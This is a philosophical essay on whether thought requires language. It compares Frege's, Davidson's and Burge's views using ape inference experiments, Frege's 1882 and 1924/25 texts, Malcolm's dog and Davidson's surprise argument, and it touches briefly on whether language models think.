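# Whether thought requires language: Frege, Burge, and the minds of animals and machines

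## The question: does having thoughts require having a language?

Whether a creature without a language can think is an old question in philosophy. In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes and John Locke held that language helps people record their thoughts and pass them on to others (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Gottlob Frege*). Gottlob Frege (1848–1925), a German mathematician and logician, later worked out an account of what a thought is and why human beings need symbols to grasp one. Donald Davidson, a twentieth-century American philosopher, argued that only a being with a language can believe or want anything. Tyler Burge, Davidson's former doctoral student, holds that many animals perceive a world independent of them and that some also think. Roskies (2015) notes in *Davidson on Believers* that how people ought to treat animals depends partly on what animals' minds can do.

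A simple test with apes illustrates the question. *Orangutans and chimpanzees show evidence of inferring when a hidden breadstick is intact or broken* (Schubiger, Fichtel and Mulcahy, 2026) describes its usual form. An experimenter shows an ape two empty opaque cups and hides food under one of them, so that the ape cannot tell which. The experimenter then briefly lifts the empty cup and lets the ape choose one cup. In *Inferences About the Location of Food in the Great Apes*, Call (2004) tested thirty bonobos, chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans, and found that as a group they picked the cup with the food even when they had neither seen nor heard what was in it.

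An ape might do that by reasoning that the food is under the left-hand cup or the right-hand cup, that it is not under the left-hand one, and that it is therefore under the right-hand one. Logicians call this pattern a disjunctive syllogism, and Engelmann and colleagues regard the apes' choices as consistent with it. But the ape may instead avoid a cup it has seen to be empty and take the other because it is the only one left. Call points out in *The "avoid the empty cup" hypothesis does not explain great apes' responses* that an ape following this rule need not expect to find food anywhere. As an intermediate possibility, the ape could keep track of two places where the food might be and eliminate one, which would lead it to expect food in the other without any premise containing "or" or "not".

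All three apes reach for the same cup. If having beliefs requires having a language, we can reject the deductive explanation without a test, and one of the simpler explanations must be right. If an experiment can show that apes deduce, having beliefs does not require a language. According to *Inference by Exclusion in Goffin Cockatoos (Cacatua goffini)*, researchers suspected until fairly recently that this kind of inference was tied to learning a complex language and so was unique to humans.

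### Terms

A representation is a state that presents something as being a certain way, and so can be accurate or inaccurate. Suppose the ape sees the left-hand cup as nearer than the right-hand one. Its visual state is accurate if the left-hand cup is nearer, and inaccurate if the lighting only makes it look nearer. A representation's veridicality condition is how the world must be for the representation to be accurate.

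Burge uses "representation" more strictly than is common in biology, keeping it for states whose accuracy or inaccuracy plays a part in explaining them. In his lecture *Origins of Perception*, which Barcellos (2026) has translated into Portuguese, he grants that one can treat almost anything as a representation. An organism's DNA could be a more or less accurate picture of its body, and a planet's orbital state a picture of its path around the sun. But scientists can explain the planet's orbit without mentioning accuracy and lose nothing.

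A proposition is what a declarative sentence expresses. "The food is under the right-hand cup" and its German translation express the same proposition, which is true if the food is there and false if it is not. A proposition's veridicality conditions are therefore truth conditions. Frege called such contents "thoughts". In his sense, a thought is true or false whether or not anyone thinks it, and is not an event in anyone's head. Thinking is the mental act of grasping or judging a thought. Two people who judge that the food is under the right-hand cup perform separate acts of thinking, but they judge the same thought.

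Philosophers disagree about what propositions are. Roskies lists sentences, sets of possible worlds (complete ways that things might be) and states of affairs as candidates. Choosing among them can prejudge whether thought requires language. If propositions are sentences, a creature without sentences seems unable to have thoughts, whereas it is hard to see why thought would require words if propositions are sets of possible worlds. Roskies avoids this problem by assuming only that human beings stand in relations such as believing to something proposition-like, and then asking whether creatures without language can do so as well.

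Those relations are propositional attitudes. Belief and desire are the standard examples, and hope and fear are others. If one ape believed that the food was under the right-hand cup and another only hoped so, they would have different attitudes to the same proposition.

"Concept" is harder to define. Byrne, in *Concepts, Belief, and Perception*, thinks the word needs a stipulated meaning. In the sense he chooses, even lizards and bees use concepts whenever they perceive, because he holds that all perception involves belief. Davidson and Burge disagree about concepts in a narrower sense, in which a concept is a component of propositional thought that can recur in many thoughts. The concept of food, for example, occurs in the thoughts that the food is under the cup, that there is no food here, and that food spoils.

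Davidson's standard for having a language is fairly demanding. As Roskies reports his view, it requires being able to speak, to express one's thoughts, and to understand other people's speech and attitudes. A parrot that has picked up some words does not meet this standard, and Roskies is willing to grant that no non-human animal does. The language requirement, the thesis that a being without a language cannot have propositional attitudes, concerns public language, so an inner code does not satisfy it. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor held that a creature with beliefs must have a "language of thought", a system of internal symbols, but need not speak or understand any public language. If he is right, an ape could have beliefs and still lack a language in Davidson's sense.

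### Three ways in which thought might depend on language

People who say that thought depends on language may have any of these claims in mind:

1. Thoughts could not exist without language.
2. Creatures of a given kind cannot think without language.
3. Nobody can tell what a creature thinks unless it has a language.

The claim about existence concerns thoughts in Frege's sense, which are the contents that thinkers can grasp. On his view, the thought that 13 is a prime number was true before anyone could count, so it does not depend on language. It does not follow that an ape can grasp that thought or any other.

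What a creature can think is a separate question. To assess the claim that thought requires language, we need to know which creatures it covers and why it is supposed to hold of them. A creature might need words because of how its mind happens to work. Perhaps its attention follows whatever strikes its senses, and only symbols let it keep a thought in mind. This is roughly Frege's explanation of why humans need words, and it doesn't rule out a creature with a different make-up thinking without them. Or a creature might need words because nothing could count as believing without them, whatever its make-up. The language requirement is this second claim, which applies to every creature.

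The claim about evidence is the easiest of the three to confuse with the others. Suppose the ape believes something about the right-hand cup. It might believe that food is under it, that a grape is, or that something good is. A person could say which, but the ape's reach fits all three, and further tests may narrow the options without ever leaving just one. Not knowing what the ape believes, however, does not prove that it believes nothing. Roskies adds that evidence can be good without being conclusive. A rash is a reason to suspect Lyme disease, even though people can have either one without the other. Sensible, predictable behaviour may be evidence of belief in the same way.

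Davidson had a theory that narrows this distinction. He was an interpretationist, meaning he thought that a creature has beliefs because it can be interpreted as having them. On that view, the best interpretation of a creature is the truth about its mind, so if only speech can support an interpretation, a speechless creature has no beliefs. Roskies replies that this fits badly with Davidson's own conviction that beliefs are real states with a physical basis. Someone who takes beliefs to be real should first ask what makes it possible to have them, and treat the question of evidence as secondary.

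Burge takes the questions in that order. Coliva (2012) describes Burge's aim as identifying the conditions that make something the kind of thing it is. An experimenter who knows those conditions knows what to look for, though experiments may still fail to find it.

### Sensing, perceiving and thinking

The question "Does the ape think?" is also too broad, because minds do several things that people loosely call thinking or representing.

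The most basic of them is sensory registration. A state of this kind varies reliably with some stimulus and guides behaviour, but it is neither accurate nor inaccurate. An amoeba's sensitivity to light is an example. In the lecture that Barcellos translated, Burge puts a paramecium's response to chemicals in the same broad family as a water pump's response to the level of the liquid. Causes, correlations and biological function explain why a paramecium swims towards something useless to it, and saying that it "got it wrong" adds nothing to that explanation.

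Perceiving objectively is a larger achievement. It means representing things and properties in the environment, as distinct from the stimulation they cause. The light that reaches the ape's eye from a cup could have come from a small cup close by or a larger one further off. From that ambiguous pattern, the visual system produces a state that represents the cup itself as having a certain size and standing at a certain distance. Burge takes the mark of objective representation to be perceptual constancy, the capacity to represent something as the same while the stimulation varies. In his account, a perception both singles out a particular thing and characterises it, for instance as round. The review of *Origins of Objectivity* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews stresses how closely this resembles the structure of a simple sentence. Burge nonetheless denies that perceptions are propositional,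 so he calls them accurate or inaccurate, never true or false.

Thinking in propositions requires the ability to use a concept without applying it to something in view. When the experimenter lifts the left-hand cup, the ape can see the bare table. To think that there is no food there, it must use the concept of food without applying it to any food it sees. Burge calls the general element in a perception or a thought, the part that characterises something, an attributive. He holds that attributives in perception stay tied to the context, but that a thinker can use concepts independently of it, as in the thought that cats are mammals.

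This scheme leaves out some capacities that Burge recognises. One is critical reason, which involves thinking about one's own attitudes and reasons as such. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* reports his view that many animals and human infants seem to have thoughts they cannot reflect on. He also believes that some capacities that pool information from several senses are neither perceptual nor propositional. An ape that keeps track of two hiding places and rules one out might be using such a capacity, which is one reason success with the cups is hard to interpret. Byrne, who holds that all perception involves belief, would not separate perceiving from believing as Burge does.

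### Where Frege, Davidson and Burge stand

Frege denied that thoughts depend on language for their existence. He held that human beings need sentences to be conscious of a thought, but late in life he wrote that there is "no contradiction" in supposing that other beings grasp the same thoughts without sentences.

Davidson held that no being can have thoughts without language. He argued that having beliefs requires having the concept of belief, and that only a language-user can have that concept. The requirement may also extend to perception. On one reading, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Davidson held that language and perceptual representation arise together, so a creature that lacks one lacks the other.

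Burge denies that objective perception requires either language or propositional thought, and he attributes it to many species, including some arthropods. He also claims that animals of several species think in propositions, because they make deductive inferences. This second claim is much more open to challenge. Aguilera (2018), in *Why the Content of Animal Thought cannot be Propositional*, accepts that animals make inferences but denies that this gives their thought a propositional structure. One can agree with Burge about perception and still agree with Davidson about belief.

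Burge's main targets in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) are P. F. Strawson, Gareth Evans, W. V. Quine and Davidson, not Frege. He objects that they place too many intellectual preconditions on perception. Strawson, for example, required general principles for recognising a body as the same one over time, and Quine required mastery of plurals, pronouns and the rest of the linguistic apparatus for telling objects apart. Burge has written about Frege for decades, from "Sinning Against Frege" in 1979 to a volume of collected essays in 2005. "Frege against Burge" refers to a contrast between their positions rather than a debate between them, since Frege died two decades before Burge was born. The contrast lies partly in their views of perception. Frege wrote in 1918 that sense impressions are not enough for seeing things and that something non-sensible must be added, which he took to be the thought.

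An ape perceives its surroundings but has no words, whereas a language model, a program that produces text after training on a vast amount of it, has words but has never perceived anything if it has learned from text alone. According to Roskies, Davidson took language to be sufficient as well as necessary for propositional attitudes, which seems to make a fluent program a believer. But his notion of having a language includes expressing one's thoughts and understanding other people's, and it is in doubt whether a program does either. Burge's account starts from perception, which he considers the most primitive form of representational mind, and fluent output alone does not show that a system perceives. The difficulty raised earlier by the cups also applies to programs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* observes that very different processes can cause similar behaviour,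 and gives toy robot dogs and computers as examples. An ape that avoids empty cups reaches for the same cup as an ape that reasons, and a program may likewise write "so it must be under the other cup" without having drawn the inference.

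## What Frege said about thoughts, symbols and speakers

Frege came to the philosophy of language from mathematics. He wanted to know whether the truths of arithmetic follow from logic alone, and he found everyday language too imprecise for the proofs, so in 1879 he published his own notation, the *Begriffsschrift* or "concept-script". Much of what he then wrote about language explains why such a notation is desirable. In a footnote to his 1918 essay "Thought", he says that language is not his proper concern there. He envies the mineralogist who can show an audience a rock-crystal, because he can only present thoughts wrapped up in sentences. He wrote even less about animals. His main remarks on them, from 1882 and 1884, both serve to make a point about human beings.

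### Thoughts, ideas and acts of thinking

Frege begins his case for thoughts by asking what kind of thing can be true or false. As Kamangar (2021) reconstructs the reasoning in *Thinking Fregean Thoughts*, Frege rules out both physical objects and the contents of people's minds. Physical objects are easy to rule out, since nobody would call a tree true, but the contents of minds take more argument. Frege used the word "idea" (*Vorstellung*) for nearly everything in a person's inner life, including sense impressions, mental images, moods and wishes, and he held that each idea has exactly one owner. Two people can see the same green field, but each has a separate impression of green, and nobody can bring both impressions into one consciousness to compare them. If ideas were the things that are true or false, a person who affirmed that three is a prime number and a person who denied it would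 each be talking about something private, and so would not be disagreeing.

Frege rejects the reply that an idea is true when it matches the world, as a portrait matches its sitter. He argues that a portrait can match in part, whereas nothing is partly true. He adds that somebody would have to say in which respect the idea must match, then explain that in turn, without end. Philosophers still defend theories of this kind, so his objections have not settled the matter. But his point about disagreement does not depend on them. When two people contradict each other, there must be something that one affirms and the other denies, and it cannot be an idea in Frege's sense, because two people cannot have the same idea.

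Frege concluded that thoughts belong to a "third realm", alongside physical things and ideas. They have no location, exist outside time and have no causal effects. Burge (1992) collects Frege's comparisons in *Frege on Knowing the Third Realm*. Frege likens a true thought that nobody has yet grasped to a planet that was interacting with other planets before anyone saw it. He also compares a mind grasping a thought to a hand grasping a pencil, which exists independently of the hand.

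Frege says that a thinker owns the act of thinking but not the thought. He writes that something in the thinker's consciousness must be "aimed at" the thought, much as a person's idea of the star Algol is about Algol without being a star. He also separates grasping a thought from judging it to be true. A mathematician can understand a conjecture and work on it for years before accepting or rejecting it. Frege could not say how a mind that exists in time grasps something outside time, and in a draft of 1897 he called this process "perhaps the most mysterious of all".

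That leaves the question of what a creature needs in order to grasp a thought at all.

### The argument of 1882

Frege gave his fullest answer for human beings in "On the Scientific Justification of a Begriffsschrift", an essay of 1882 in which he recommended his notation to a wider public. He compares the invention of symbols to the discovery that a sailor can use the wind to sail against the wind. Symbols are things that people see and hear, and people use them to escape the pull of what they see and hear. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy prints the passage at length. The argument runs roughly as follows:

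1. Attention turns outward by nature, and sense impressions are far more vivid than memory images. At first, therefore, impressions determine the course of ideas almost by themselves, as they do in animals.
2. A creature that can move about and change things has some control over its impressions, and most animals have this control. But it reaches only as far as what the creature can make present to its senses.
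3. A perception can gather a group of memory images around it without any symbol, but the next perception makes them fade.
4. A person can produce a symbol at will. The symbol fixes an idea, further ideas gather around it, and the person can choose one of those and symbolise it in turn.
5. Someone who applies the same symbol to different but similar things is no longer symbolising any one of them. The symbol now stands for what they have in common, which is the concept. Since nobody can perceive a concept, it needs a perceptible representative in order to appear to us.

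So without symbols, Frege concludes, human beings would scarcely rise to conceptual thinking.

The opening claim is empirical psychology, and Frege offers no observations to support it. A loud noise plausibly does usually drive out a faint memory, but a less vivid impression can still control attention. If a hungry animal ignores a bright and noisy scene and goes to the place where it buried food, it is guided by a memory despite stronger impressions. Frege's "almost" allows for such cases, but the more of them there are, the less need there is for symbols.

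Frege's remark about movement concedes more to animals than he seems to notice. An animal that can return to a place can revive a fading idea by looking again, which does part of what a symbol does. But he is right that movement has a limit, because no animal can walk up to something that no longer exists or was never perceptible, such as a number. This step in his argument is therefore strongest for numbers, the subject he cared about and needed it for.

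The Encyclopedia points out that the move from fleeting images to steady symbols leaves a gap, because it doesn't explain why the memory of a symbol should resist new impressions better than other memories do. A written mark stays on the page, but its reader still has to remember what it stands for. Frege says something relevant later in the essay, when he answers a different objection, that nobody could devise a notation for science until science was complete. He replies that ordinary language raises the same puzzle, because language is supposed to have made reason possible, yet people could hardly have invented language without reason. He thinks the circle is harmless. Physicists need instruments, and engineers need physics to build them, but each advance in one allows an advance in the other. On the Encyclopedia's reading, reason likewise lets people hold on to a small first stock of symbols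 despite the flood of impressions. Using those symbols strengthens their reason, which lets them invent more.

That closes the gap, but it also implies that some mental power can resist sensation without language, because whatever keeps the first symbols in memory must work before there are any others to help it. Frege himself calls this power reason. He can still maintain that it would stay feeble in creatures that never developed symbols, but he can't maintain that there is nothing but sensation without symbols.

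The step about concepts is the most ambitious of the five. A child must notice that a second animal resembles the first before calling it "dog", so the sensitivity to likeness comes before the word. Frege could answer that noticing a likeness falls short of thinking about the common feature itself. His wording fits that answer, since he says that the concept needs a representative in order to appear to us. But then the symbol gives us access to a concept that was already there to be grasped. The Encyclopedia likewise concludes that the argument concerns whether concepts become available to us, not whether they could exist without symbols.

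That step also assumes that a concept can enter the mind in no other way. A philosopher who believes in innate ideas will reject this assumption, and Frege had some sympathy with innate ideas. Two years later, in *The Foundations of Arithmetic*, he approved of Leibniz's view that the whole of arithmetic is innate in us in a "virtual" form. To repair the argument, the Encyclopedia suggests that even an innate idea may go unused until something draws attention to it, and that perceptible symbols, backed by reason, can compete with other perceptible things for a person's attention.

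The repaired argument is the best version, but every step concerns what catches and holds the attention of a creature with senses and a memory like ours. It therefore shows at most that such creatures depend on symbols as a matter of psychological cause and effect. A creature with steadier memory or attention might think without symbols, and finding one would not refute any principle about the nature of thought.

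Frege's 1882 argument concerns symbols in general, of which language is only one part. Milkov makes this point in *The Latest Frege* as an objection to Michael Dummett, the British philosopher who did most to make Frege a central figure in English-language philosophy. Frege chose the name "concept-script" partly because its written symbols express their subject matter directly, without speech. A creature that never spoke but thought with the help of gestures or marks would meet all the argument's requirements. A purely internal code of the kind Fodor proposed would not meet them, because Frege's symbols have to be perceptible.

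### The dog and the moon

Frege's most direct statement about animals is in section 31 of *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884), where he criticizes the philosopher Julius Baumann's account of the number one. Baumann had suggested that a thing counts as one because it is undivided and stands out from its surroundings. Frege replies that if that were all, we should expect animals to have some notion of unity too. He doubts that a dog looking at the moon has even the haziest idea of what we mean by the word "one".

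Frege grants that the dog certainly distinguishes individual objects. Another dog, its master and the stone it plays with must appear to it just as bounded, self-contained and undivided as they do to us. It will also notice whether it has to defend itself against one dog or many. But he thinks it improbable that the dog has any awareness, however dim, of something common to two quite different occasions, such as being bitten by one larger dog and chasing one cat. He infers that we recognise unity through "higher mental powers" that distinguish us from animals, and that Locke was wrong to think the idea of unity comes with every object outside us and every idea within us.

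In this passage Frege denies the dog only one very abstract concept, and it does not follow that the dog lacks the concept of a cat. He gives no evidence for the denial. He uses it as a premise that he expects readers to share, to show that being undivided cannot be the essential part of the concept of one. He attributes the difference to mental powers rather than to the dog's lack of the word, which fits his 1882 remark that reason must to some degree come before language.

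Frege's concession about perception matters just as much. A dog that perceives its master as a separate, self-contained thing perceives more than changing colours and smells. In 1884 Frege seems to have thought that animals can do this without any of the powers that distinguish humans.

### What sense impressions leave out

A passage in Frege's 1918 paper "Thought" is hard to reconcile with that. Arguing against the view that everything is an idea in somebody's mind, he imagines two people looking at the same tree. Their retinal images differ, so their visual impressions differ too, yet both see one tree in one place. Having visual impressions is therefore necessary for seeing things but not sufficient. Something "non-sensible" must also come in, and without it everyone would remain shut up in an inner world. He adds that perhaps there is a being that has sense impressions but never sees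 or touches a thing.

Scholars disagree about what this non-sensible addition is. Rousse (2015) reviews the candidates in *Demythologizing the Third Realm*. Dummett took it to be a thought, or something like one. Wolfgang Malzkorn objected that Frege also uses the non-sensible something to explain how we grasp thoughts, so on Dummett's reading we would grasp thoughts by grasping a thought. Malzkorn proposed instead a faculty that turns impressions into perceptions. Frege speaks in the essay of a special mental capacity, "the power of thinking", and the Encyclopedia connects this with what he had called reason in 1882. Taking the addition to be this capacity seems the most natural reading, since it makes Frege consistent over thirty-six years and avoids the circularity.

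Frege ties seeing to thinking. Burge summarises Frege's position in a note, saying that objective perception requires perceptual belief, which requires grasping thoughts. (Burge rejects this view of perception in his own later work.) An example from Frege's manuscripts supports the summary. Frege says that seeing *that* a flower has five petals is more than having a visual experience, because it involves thinking and judging.

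The dog in Frege's 1884 example distinguishes its master from a stone. If seeing things always requires the power of thinking, then either the dog has that power or it does not see its master and has only impressions, like the being Frege imagines. Frege could also have said that seeing a thing requires less than seeing that something is so, and that the dog does only the former. He does not discuss the case in "Thought", and his examples of the tree and the five petals support different answers. Anyone who quotes the 1918 essay as his considered view of animal perception is therefore attributing to him an answer he did not give there.

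### The late text on beings without sentences

Frege's clearest statement about language is in "Sources of Knowledge of Mathematics and the Mathematical Natural Sciences", which he wrote in 1924/25 and submitted for publication shortly before he died. While explaining how logical errors enter human thinking, he says that our thinking is closely tied to language and, through language, to the world of the senses. Perhaps, he says, thinking begins as speech and then becomes silent speech in the imagination. He adds that mathematicians can think in formulas, but that people perceive formulas through the senses too.

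Frege then says that a thought has no necessary connection with any one sentence, because different sentences can express the same thought. But a human being who is conscious of a thought must connect it with some sentence or other. Frege says this necessity comes from our nature, not from the nature of the thought, and he finds no contradiction in supposing that other beings grasp the same thoughts without clothing them in anything perceptible. A page later he adds that if we look past how thinking goes on in an individual's mind and attend to its true nature, we cannot equate thinking with speaking, and thinking then has priority.

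So late in life Frege explicitly rejected the language requirement. This does very little to show that animals think, though, because he said only that there is no contradiction in beings who think without language, which tells us almost nothing about whether they exist. The beings he has in mind also seem quite unlike animals. The Encyclopedia compares them with God and the angels in Leibniz, who need no language because their senses never distract them. Animals, according to the 1882 essay, are even more at the mercy of their senses than we would be without symbols.

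### Did Frege put language before thought?

Many philosophers nevertheless associate Frege with the idea that thought depends on language, largely because of Dummett. He credited Frege with replacing the theory of knowledge, which had been the foundation of philosophy since Descartes, with the theory of meaning. His favourite illustration comes from *The Foundations of Arithmetic*, where Frege asks how numbers are given to us if we have no ideas or intuitions of them. On Dummett's reading, Frege turns this into a question about how number words refer and answers it with an account of language. A philosopher who treats thought in general this way will explain what it is to have a thought by explaining what it is to understand a sentence. That explanation leaves out creatures without language, though Dummett himself allowed that animals have "proto-thoughts", which fall short of real thoughts.

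Frege's writings give good support to something close to the view that thought requires language. He usually introduces thoughts as the senses of sentences. He writes that a thought is clothed in the perceptible garb of a sentence, and that this is how we can grasp it. In the early 1880s he said that people think in words or, failing that, in mathematical or other symbols. In *The Foundations of Arithmetic* he describes the objective as, among other things, what can be expressed in words.

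Rousse builds the most developed case on the 1918 essay. He notices that when Frege looks at something there, he usually has company. Frege sees a green field while walking with a companion, holds a strawberry that his companion also sees, and looks at a tree that someone else sees in the same place. Rousse thinks the other person is essential, because perceiving that the tree is over there means taking a stand that someone else could accept or contradict, which nobody can do with a groan. He concludes that the non-sensible something is the capacity to tell an assertion from an expression of private feeling, and that we exercise this capacity through language. Following Thomas Ricketts, he treats the third realm as a metaphor. On this reading, when Frege says that thoughts are independent of thinkers, he is redescribing the fact that speakers can agree and disagree about the same thing.

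The 1918 passage does not support Rousse's reading, which implies that a creature that can't assert or deny anything lacks what opens up the external world. That reading would bring Frege close to the position some readers find in Davidson, that language and perceptual representation arise together. But Frege goes on to say that, since the decisive factor is non-sensible, perhaps something non-sensible could lead us to thoughts "even without the cooperation of sense impressions". A mind with no sense impressions hears no speech and reads no writing. Rousse could reply that words are only the instrument of the capacity and that the capacity itself is not sensible, which is how he describes it. But then the capacity could in principle exist without the instrument, and Frege is speculating about that possibility. Rousse also cites the text of 1924/25 for the claim that human beings must connect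 a conscious thought with a sentence, but Frege immediately attributes this necessity to our own nature, not to the nature of the thought.

Burge takes Frege's third realm literally. He argues that Frege says repeatedly, over decades and without qualification, that thoughts do not depend on us, and in one text calls them "absolutely independent of our thinking". A philosopher who believed that thoughts were a by-product of linguistic practice would have had to say so somewhere, and Burge finds no place where Frege does. He also cites Frege's scorn for a writer named Achelis, who wanted to derive the norms of thinking from human psychology. Frege asks whether the laws of logic are then like the grammar of a language, which may change with time. In Burge's view, thoughts as Frege conceived them bear no essential relation to language, and people have confused how Frege discovers logical structure,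 often by studying sentences, with what that structure is.

Rousse replies that Frege often warns readers about his metaphors, apologising for "grasp" and for calling functions "unsaturated". He does, and this is a reason not to build a theory on the metaphor of grasping, but it does not show that Frege meant the independence of thoughts metaphorically. Rousse has to extend the apology to the third realm himself. Kamangar looks for a middle position. On her reading, only the truth of a thought is timeless and independent of minds, while its being consists in the possibility that thinkers share it in discourse. Her reading gives speakers a larger role than Burge's does. But she bases the possibility of sharing on thinkers' common capacities for cognition and reasoning, which need not begin with speech.

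The passages in which Frege focuses on sentences settle less than they seem to, and a distinction in Heck's *Do Demonstratives Have Senses?* helps to explain why. Heck treats it as a definition that Fregean thoughts are the contents of propositional attitudes such as belief. The claim that a sentence also has a thought as its sense is a further one, and it is bold because it implies that what we say is the same kind of thing as what we believe. If the two claims are separate, Frege can hold that every declarative sentence expresses a thought and leave open whether every thinker has sentences.

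Dummett could discount the text of 1924/25 because he judged Frege's few writings from 1919 to 1925 to be "not of high quality", as Milkov quotes him. Milkov disagrees, mainly because of what those writings say about geometry. Even if Dummett was right about their quality, the point about language does not depend on them alone. Frege had already written in 1882 that reason must in part precede language, and in 1918 he was looking for a power of thinking behind perception. The late text makes explicit what the earlier ones imply. The balance of evidence is against Dummett's claim of priority, if it means that Frege explained thinking by explaining language. Frege thought an account of language could only be part of an account of thinking, since people would have had no language without a capacity for thought.

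### What Frege held about animals

The dispute over the third realm hardly affects the question of whether animals can think. But Burge's reading brings out a condition that Frege placed on thinkers. To judge is to aim at truth, so anyone who judges is subject to the laws of logic. Frege also seems to have believed that to count as a thinker at all, a being must be disposed to accept the simplest logical truths, such as that everything is identical with itself. A being that really gave them up would become confused and eventually stop judging. Burge adds that a thinker may acknowledge these truths only implicitly, in the way it thinks.

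This is a requirement of reason, and it does not mention words. Frege would probably have said that animals fail it. He attributed the recognition of unity to mental powers that animals lack, and he held that their impressions almost entirely determine the course of their ideas. But he did not state in any of these texts that animals cannot grasp thoughts. The closest he came was calling it improbable that a dog has the concept of one.

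Frege thought human beings have language because a "logical disposition", along with others such as the poetic, was at work when they formed it. So he would probably have said that if animals neither speak nor think, the lack of this disposition explains both, and their silence is more a sign of the lack than its cause. Language would enter the explanation again only later, as the tool human beings used to extend their reason.

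Frege had a low opinion of animal minds, but this was a view about how animals happen to be. He had no argument that a creature without language could not think, and in the end he denied that the idea of such a creature thinking was contradictory. Evidence could have changed his mind about dogs, and he described roughly what it would be: some sign that a dog is aware of what the one cat it chases and the one larger dog that bites it have in common.

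## Davidson's arguments that belief requires language

Davidson tried to supply the argument that Frege lacked, mainly in *Thought and Talk* (1975; Portuguese translation by Marcelo Fischborn, *Pensamento e Fala*, 2013) and *Rational Animals* (1982). He observed that many philosophers had said that thought depends on language, but very few had argued for it.

Davidson claims that a creature without a language has no thoughts at all, and the ability he cares about most is interpreting what others say. He does not reduce thinking to silent speech, and he allows that people have thoughts they cannot put into words. By "thoughts" he means propositional attitudes, not contents in Frege's sense, and he calls any creature that has them rational, however muddled they are. Snails and week-old babies are not rational by this standard. He is less direct about other animals. He gave at least ten talks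 titled "Why Animals Can't Think", but later called the title tendentious because his argument was about creatures without language. He also believed that only human beings have a language, but he did not argue for this. He added that he saw no reason to be less kind to creatures that lack thoughts.

### Malcolm's dog

The American philosopher Norman Malcolm told a story to show that dogs think. A dog chases the neighbour's cat. The cat runs towards an oak, swerves at the last moment and goes up a maple. The dog misses the swerve, rears up against the oak and barks into its branches. People watching would say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, and Malcolm holds that they would have the sort of evidence such a claim needs.

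Davidson has two reasons for doubting that the dog believes the cat went up the oak. The first is that human beliefs distinguish between descriptions of the same thing, and the dog's behaviour does not. The oak may be both the oldest tree in sight and the tree the cat climbed last time. A person can believe that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight without believing that it went up the tree it climbed last time, but it is unclear what would make one of these beliefs, rather than the other, the dog's. Philosophers call this feature of belief reports opacity, meaning that a true report can become false when we replace one description of a thing with another. In Roskies's example, Lois Lane believes that Superman is a hero but may not believe that Clark Kent is. Davidson suspects that if we drop opacity when we talk about dogs, we are no longer attributing propositional attitudes to them.

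We could say that the dog believes, of that tree, that the cat went up it, and leave open how the dog thinks of the tree. Davidson answers that the dog must still think of it in some way, so the problem remains. He is right, but the dog's behaviour can be some evidence of how it thinks of things. Suppose a dog's owner comes home in a mask and an unfamiliar coat. The dog growls at him until it catches his scent, and then it wags its tail. It took him for a stranger when it saw him but recognized him as its master once it smelled him, which looks much like opacity without words. Likewise, if the age of trees never affected what the dog did, that would be a reason to deny that it thinks of the oak as the oldest.

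Such tests will never single out exactly one English sentence. But in "The Second Person" (1992), Davidson accepts that even for people, different interpretations may fit everything a speaker could ever say, and he finds this no more worrying than having several temperature scales. The dog's case would then differ in how many interpretations fit, which is a difference of degree. Roskies adds that even if propositional attitudes and sentences both have definite contents, it does not follow that only language can give a state a definite content.

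Davidson's other doubt rests on holism, the view that having any one belief requires having many others. To think that the cat went up a tree, the dog must think of something as a tree. Davidson doubts that it can do this unless it also believes many general things about trees, such as that they grow, need soil and water, have leaves or needles, and burn. No particular belief of this kind is required, but if a creature had none, nothing would make its belief a belief about trees. Hoping or fearing that the cat went up the tree requires the same background beliefs. Davidson says that wherever we start, we soon come to beliefs that the first one depends on and that we have no idea how to look for in a dog.

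Yet a dog does have expectations about trees, and may expect cats to climb them and itself to be unable to follow. It presumably has no views about soil, but a two-year-old who points and says "tree" may have none either. If the background of other beliefs only has to be large and mostly correct, a dog's may be large enough for beliefs about trees as dogs know them. If it has to resemble an educated adult's, many people will lack beliefs about trees too. Davidson comes close to accepting this in *Thought and Talk*, where he wonders whether the ancients who supposedly believed that the earth was flat had beliefs about the earth at all, since they did not know that it is one of several large, cold bodies circling a hot star. A standard that puts those beliefs in doubt is too strict to apply to dogs.

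Davidson did not think these two considerations proved his thesis. He concluded only that "there probably can't be much thought without language". This more modest claim has some experimental support. Roskies describes a study by Boysen and colleagues in which chimpanzees had to classify relations between objects, not just the objects. Untrained chimpanzees failed to learn this, while chimpanzees that had learned symbols for "same" and "different" succeeded. The successful chimpanzees had symbols but no language in Davidson's sense, so the result fits Frege's 1882 view of symbols at least as well as it fits Davidson's view of speech.

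### The main argument

Davidson acknowledges that we explain and sometimes predict what dogs and even frogs do by saying what they want and believe, and that we have no practical general alternative. This counts against the language requirement, but he replies that a useful explanation can be false. Someone who knew nothing about heat-seeking missiles might do well by supposing that a missile wants to destroy an aeroplane and believes it can do so by moving as it does. Davidson points out that the desires and beliefs belonged to the people who designed it. He admits that animals behave much more like us than missiles do, and that for animals we often lack a better explanation. The example therefore shows only that successful prediction does not prove belief. To show that dogs lack beliefs, he has to find something that belief requires and only language can supply.

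He presents his argument in two steps. With the supporting claims written out, it runs as follows:

1. A creature that has any propositional attitude has beliefs.
2. A creature that has beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. To have the concept of belief, a creature must grasp the contrast between what it believes and what is true. It shows this grasp in surprise.
4. Only a creature that communicates in a language can grasp that contrast.
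5. So a creature without a language has no propositional attitudes.

Few people dispute the first claim. Davidson supports the second with an example in which he believes there is a coin in his pocket, turns the pocket out and finds none. Being surprised, unlike being startled, requires having beliefs. But having the belief about the coin and then losing it is not enough for surprise. He must also notice that what he believed a moment ago was false, and this is a belief about a belief. He then asserts that anyone with the stock of beliefs needed to have any belief at all must be open to such surprises.

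Davidson's coin example is better evidence about surprise than about belief. An animal could look for food where it expected some, find nothing and search elsewhere without ever considering that its earlier expectation had been false. It would change its expectations in response to what it found, without having any opinion about them. Davidson has to say that such an animal believes nothing, but the coin example does not show this, because the person in it already has the concept of belief.

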